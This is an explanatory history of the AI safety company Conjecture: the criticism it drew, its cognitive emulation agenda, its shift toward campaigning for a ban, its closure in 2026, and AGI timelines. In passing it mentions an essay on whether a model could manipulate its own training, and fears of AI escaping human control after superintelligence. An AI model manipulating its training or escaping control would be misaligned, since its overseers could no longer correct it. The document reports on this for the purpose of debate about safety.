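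Omega's argument about competition addressed the assumption in Leahy's reply to Perez. If Conjecture found a product that sold, they argued, a competitor could copy it and improve on it by paying for access to OpenAI's latest model. Conjecture would then have to train a frontier model itself, adding to the race, or buy access from a frontier company, helping to fund the race. A successful product would also attract more investment to the industry. The crowded market for transcription supports the claim that products like Conjecture's were easy to copy. It does not show that Conjecture would have responded by training a frontier model, and Omega offered no evidence that it planned to. Omega thought Conjecture's contribution to the race was far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

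The most personal part of the critique concerned Leahy's record. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he announced that he had reproduced GPT-2. Omega compared his model with the original by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). On a standard text dataset, Leahy's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 43.79, the GPT-2 of the same size scored 18.34, and even the smallest GPT-2 scored 29.41. Leahy had already admitted that he had mixed test data into the training data and taken his samples from a half-trained model. Omega credited him with an impressive student project and with admitting his mistakes, but thought the episode showed a lack of rigour that had persisted.

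Omega also criticised his changes of mind about releasing models. In 2019 he released smaller versions and the training code, but held back the full model until a week after OpenAI released its own. He later supported open release at EleutherAI, then adopted strict secrecy at Conjecture. This could be inconsistency or a reasonable response to different circumstances. Omega themselves found his arguments for EleutherAI's releases plausible.

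They also blamed Leahy for helping to bring about Stability AI, a company that raised $100 million and released the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server. This is relevant to the argument about incentives because it shows that a project begun for safety can supply people to a company with other aims. It is weaker evidence about Leahy, because he founded Conjecture, not Stability.

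Omega's most serious accusations rest on confidential sources, and readers have no way to check them:

- Leahy told investors that Conjecture was very interested in products, while its main focus was safety. One experienced researcher recalled him saying that he would do this.
- Conjecture presented itself to government as having a standing in AI safety that it did not have.
- Its policy work was costing the field goodwill among policymakers.

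A commenter called Marius had asked current and former staff about the first accusation and had heard the opposite, that Leahy was open with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction. Omega replied that their sources had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders who had taken part in the negotiations. On the second accusation, Erik, a researcher from a Berkeley centre for AI safety, thought that Leahy knew the field well enough to advise a government and that perhaps ten or so people were more expert.

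Omega advised people not to work at Conjecture and funders not to give it more money until it had fixed its governance. Omega also asked organisers of conferences and training programmes to reconsider how much standing they gave it.

### Conjecture's reply

Omega had sent Conjecture a draft, and published the company's response with the critique. Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research had been weak, and noted that they had said so publicly months before, but objected that Omega had ignored the company's current direction. They also believed that most of the material came from the confidential discussions with FTX's regrantors, and that someone had therefore broken confidentiality. Omega answered that over 90% of the material was public information or its own opinion, and removed two details that might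 have come from those discussions.

Conjecture's leaders mainly argued in response that the race was driven by OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it. The leaders wrote that anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban and oppose those companies. Yet Omega recommended working on the alignment teams of all three. Omega agreed that the other companies were worrying, but did not see how that answered its concerns about Conjecture.

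The reply did not address the proposal for an outside board, or what Conjecture would do if a competitor copied its product. If intentions drive the race more than profit does, as Conjecture's leaders argued, then how a company behaves depends mainly on the intentions of whoever controls it, which is why Omega wanted outsiders to have a say.

### Judging high-risk research by early results

Marius objected to judging Conjecture by its first year of research. He argued that the company was making long bets, most of which would fail even if the strategy was sound, and that critics who punish early failure push researchers towards small, safe projects. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, another commenter, Rohin, asked how funders should then decide, since anyone can claim to be making long bets. He wanted specific reasons to expect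 a success from this team.

Marius conceded that the results so far were not that impressive, but said the company had responded well to them by working in shorter cycles. He also knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's interpretability work, including the report on sparse autoencoders. Omega replied that $10 million and twenty people were a lot to support on speculation alone. They contrasted Conjecture with the Alignment Research Center, whose theory team had three people and was led by Paul Christiano, who already had important results. Marius answered that only about eight people at Conjecture had worked on the public research.

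Marius was right that early failures are modest evidence. Suppose a strong team has a 10% chance of a major result from each project and a weak team has a 2% chance. Six projects in a row will produce nothing 53% of the time for the strong team and 89% of the time for the weak one. Someone who started at 50% confidence that a team was strong should end at about 37%. The judgement therefore depends mostly on what people believed about the team beforehand, and Omega had a point there, because the founders had little earlier alignment research to show.

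They also disagreed about how much evidence a public warning needs. Marius wanted a very high standard for telling people not to work somewhere. Rohin replied that a company always has reasons to recommend itself, while outsiders have reasons to keep quiet, so a high standard for warnings would leave readers with only the company's side. Marius changed his mind, though he still wanted milder wording. By 16 June, the critics had softened their advice in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They now preferred most other AI safety organisations to Conjecture and described the few people the company might suit.

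The critique scored 154 from 136 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum and 24 from 105 on LessWrong. A commenter called Oli strongly disagreed with its conclusions about Conjecture in *omega s shortform*, a thread on the critics' own page. But after FTX, he wanted more people to examine organisations this way, and he thought the section on Leahy's character was the most important part.

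## New directions and the end of the company, 2023 to 2026

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture had decided in November 2022 to concentrate on one agenda. Leahy and Alfour announced it on 25 February 2023 in *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal to build AI systems, called CoEms, that reason in human-like steps. They put off the goal of an aligned AGI and set out to build a "boundable" system, which they thought much simpler. Its developers would be able to predict what it could do before they ran it, and to keep its abilities within the human range.

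Leahy and Alfour objected to the way companies were making AI. Training a larger network with more data and computation gives it abilities that nobody designed. Researchers can forecast how far its average prediction error will fall but not which abilities it will gain, so they may not notice when a harmless system becomes a dangerous one. The two founders called any computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic". They wanted to use as little of it as they could and to keep track of where they used it.

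Conjecture borrowed an idea from Rust, a programming language that prevents unsafe use of computer memory by default. A programmer who needs an exception has to mark that code "unsafe", so others know where to check for problems. A CoEm could likewise contain neural networks, as long as its designers marked the opaque parts and nothing unexpected happened outside them.

Leahy and Alfour wanted a CoEm to emulate human thought processes rather than brain cells, so that it would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". People would trust it because they could inspect how it worked. An older idea, simulating a particular person's brain on a computer, would produce another black box, which people would trust only because they believed the copy was accurate.

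For example, a hypothetical firm could check its suppliers' invoices by giving each one to a chatbot and asking whether to pay. In the kind of system Conjecture had in mind, a language model might only copy out the supplier's name, the items and the total. Ordinary code would then find the matching order, compare the figures and send any mismatch to staff. If the firm overpaid, staff could go back through the steps to see whether the model had misread the total or the code had picked the wrong order. The model would never make payment decisions, so any unexpected ability it had would matter less.

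Splitting a task into steps does not make it reliable by itself. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of going right, all 20 go right only 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. The method therefore depends on people or code catching errors between steps.

Leahy and Alfour thought this easier than aligning an AGI because people already know a good deal about managing minds of human ability. Laws and workplaces are designed for minds with roughly human limits. Developers who could keep an AI system within those limits could rely on the same institutions, whereas an AGI might exceed the limits without warning. As a test, the founders proposed that anyone should be able to replace the people in an organisation with CoEms without much change in how it behaves. They also expected CoEms to take on new tasks as flexibly as employees do, and thought that designers could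 mostly leave out human emotions and desires.

They did not expect a CoEm to be safe without supervision, or to stop a careless or malicious user. Leahy discussed the proposal again in June 2023 on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of his public statements, he distinguished a system that does what its user asks within known bounds from one that would refuse a harmful request. Conjecture was trying to build only the first. He warned that people could still remove a system's limits, or run it in a loop that let it act on its own. The founders hoped to use CoEms to speed up research on aligning more powerful AI before anyone deployed an AGI.

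### Objections to the proposal

Many readers on LessWrong complained about the lack of detail. One wrote that the proposal "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda", because if anyone knew how to build human-like systems without opaque parts, little of the alignment problem would remain. Others asked for a single concrete line of research. Leahy and Alfour had written that they would share few technical details while other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Another reader asked why anyone would hide a method for controlling it. Leahy had given a possible answer the year before, when he argued that making models do what people want also makes them better products. But without the details, outsiders had to take the method on trust from founders who had just written that most of their research had made no meaningful progress.

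A keen chess player questioned the founders' chess example. The player looked a few moves ahead, but no further than as a beginner, and had heard that grandmasters don't look much further either. Most of the player's skill came from an intuition about good moves and positions, which had developed over many puzzles and games and which the player could not explain. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, seemed to play the same way. If that is right, a program that was good at chess for human reasons would have an opaque network at its centre. Leahy and Alfour had conceded in a footnote that much of human intuition counts as Magic. Their method therefore looks best suited to work that people can already write down as a series of steps, and least useful where people rely on judgement.

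Others doubted that human limits would keep a system safe. One reader argued that a single human-level system running at human speed offers a company little more than a new employee would. But a thousand copies running a thousand times faster would do a million years of thinking every year, which the reader thought would make them a completely different and more dangerous system. Another reader replied that developers could edit a CoEm's connections, wipe its memory and rerun it through thousands of tests, none of which they can do to an employee. This is a real advantage for controlling one copy, but it is less relevant to many copies doing a million years of work together. A third commenter argued more generally that having several parts does not by itself make a system safe or understandable.

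The objection about time was the most awkward for Conjecture. Leahy and Alfour admitted that their path to AGI was slower than the usual one, although they expected AGI within years. One reader thought the project would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. The reader estimated that Conjecture would need hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars to finish in two or three years. It seemed to have a handful of people and a few million dollars. These figures may be too high, because the reader had in mind research on the brain's circuits, which the founders did not plan to copy. But even a much shorter project would have to finish before rivals who accepted no such restrictions. The reader concluded that Conjecture needed someone to give it more time.

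### From interpretability to cognitive software

The proposal also made Conjecture's work harder for others to use. One LessWrong reader now expected much less from the company. The reader argued that a small organisation is most useful when it makes parts that others can adopt, as Conjecture had with its interpretability research, but that a CoEm would matter only if the whole plan succeeded. Someone else liked the proposal because it was all-or-nothing, arguing that researchers neglect projects that will either fail or succeed on a large scale.

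Before the change, staff were still pursuing many lines of thought. In the month before the proposal, they published one essay arguing that a model would find it extremely difficult to manipulate its own training, and another on whether AI could acquire empathy, according to Conjecture's *Latest Articles*. Some of the company's key researchers left around the time of the new agenda. Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the sparse autoencoder report, recalled in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) that he joined Conjecture, "got into interpretability" and "helped start the SAE [sparse autoencoder] boom".

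In October 2023 Conjecture published an introduction to cognitive emulation for a wider audience. It described all human work, "from writing an email to designing a spaceship", as patterns of thought that a system could learn and reproduce. The company made much the same pitch to customers on its product page, *Cognitive Emulation*, where it complained that when GPT-4 gives a wrong answer, the user may not notice and cannot repair the reasoning. A cognitive emulation system would show its steps in ordinary language and let the user edit them. Unlike with Verbalize, the company's transcription tool, the safety research was itself the selling point.

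*Conjecture: 2 Years*, from February 2024, described the design in more detail. As *Lessons from Connor Leahy* summarises it, staff would break a mental task into small parts and then combine them using language models and conventional software. They expected the result to be worse than a leading chatbot at some creative tasks but more reliable at fixed sequences of steps. That trade-off is sensible for checking invoices but harder to justify for the founders' larger ambition, since alignment research is not a fixed sequence of steps.

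By December 2024 the company was calling its approach "cognitive software". The roadmap it published that month relied more on ordinary software engineering, with developers writing down what each part should do, keeping the parts separate and testing them. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* says the roadmap described mathematical proofs that a system will meet its specification (formal guarantees) as a distant possibility.

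This gave engineers something more definite to do than "minimise Magic". They can specify that the items on an invoice must add up to its total, and code can check this every time. But nobody knows how to write such a specification for "summarise this letter fairly", which is the kind of job developers use language models for. The roadmap was a plan for building AI systems that people could check, and Conjecture had not shown that the plan worked for general intelligence.

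### From technical research to a ban

The founders had at first doubted that coordination between AI developers was tractable. By November 2022 they had changed their minds, and the company held a series of discussions with people from other organisations. In one, on 11 December 2022, Alfour and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center discussed their main disagreements about alignment on Slack. Conjecture published the transcript in February 2024.

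The company soon wanted more than voluntary coordination. In 2023 Leahy recommended three measures to the House of Lords, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*. Developers as well as users would be liable for damage that an AI system caused, which would give a company selling voice-cloning software, for example, a reason to prevent fraud. Governments would cap the computation that anyone could use to train a model. They would also test in advance that they could halt a dangerous system after its release. Leahy also called for a moratorium on training runs that used unprecedented amounts of computation, arguing that nobody could predict what abilities they would produce.

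In October 2023 Conjecture posted a paper proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a global moratorium on development by anyone else. The proposal answers a reader's earlier question about whether Conjecture expected users to prefer CoEms or lawmakers to ban the alternatives. If a ban removed faster competitors, a slower and more restricted kind of AI would no longer have to beat them, but this made the technical plan depend on a treaty that no government had agreed to.

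Some people in AI safety objected that the company had become too confrontational. One critic argued that Conjecture's pessimism was a minority view even among safety researchers, and that a minority should not take drastic steps that most reasonable people consider dangerous. The critic put more hope in cooperation with AI companies, including outside tests of their models. Conjecture worried that such tests would add a little safety while making an unsafe course look acceptable. Their disagreement depends on how dangerous that course is. If modest safeguards would probably be enough, confrontation puts useful cooperation at risk. If they would not, cooperation may delay the only measures that could work.

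Leahy did much of his policy work through ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, had earlier co-written a post with Alfour about the race to AGI, which LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists. ControlAI has drafted bills for the UK and the US. More than 100 UK lawmakers support its campaign, according to ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, and since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff. The campaign has reached legislators, but that is still well short of passing a law. Leahy also gave evidence to Canada's House of Commons in 2025, urging governments to prevent superintelligence at home and by international agreement.

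### The closing of Conjecture

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and he explained the decision in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, on his own website. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, which summarises his account, the company closed after changing its product in 2025, and limited funding and commercial competition had pushed the research off course.

The company lasted about four years, so it must have found more money or spent less than the critics writing as Omega had estimated. Competition became a problem, as Omega had predicted, but Leahy's account ends with a new product and then closure, not a frontier model.

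According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy also argued in the retrospective that technology had advanced faster than the institutions that ought to govern it, and that technical progress alone would not be enough. He still wanted technology to serve people, so he chose to work toward that through policy. He is now ControlAI's US Executive Director (ControlAI, *Connor Leahy*).

Looking back, he thought being in London had helped by keeping the company at some distance from San Francisco, where many people wanted AI to advance faster.

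### The short timelines four years on

Progress since the launch has been fast and, as the founders expected, has come from large neural networks. In *A beginning for mathematics*, published in September 2026, the mathematician Litt (2026) recalled that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers in 2023. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by September 2026 they were solving major open questions by themselves. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 research papers in mathematics. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) wrote that AI was now "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking work across many areas of mathematics.

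Leahy's own view had moved in the same direction. In January 2023 he thought two to five major insights were still missing. In an interview later that year, after the release of GPT-4, he said he saw no obvious bottleneck to further progress except engineering, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*. Also in 2023, Maris Sala surveyed the company's staff on when they expected AGI to arrive and how likely they thought advanced AI was to cause human extinction.

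In January 2023, Leahy gave a 30% chance of AGI within four or five years, which means by January 2027 or January 2028. If AGI has not arrived by then, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast, because he gave that outcome a 70% chance.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario with a similar schedule, in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. The scenario depends on each generation of AI systems speeding up the research that produces the next.

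Nobody has yet observed superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, and Leahy said in 2026 that it did not yet exist. The loss of human control that he fears would follow has not been observed either, and fast progress in mathematics does not show whether it would happen. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, he thinks governments cannot wait to find out, because they could not reliably take back control afterwards.
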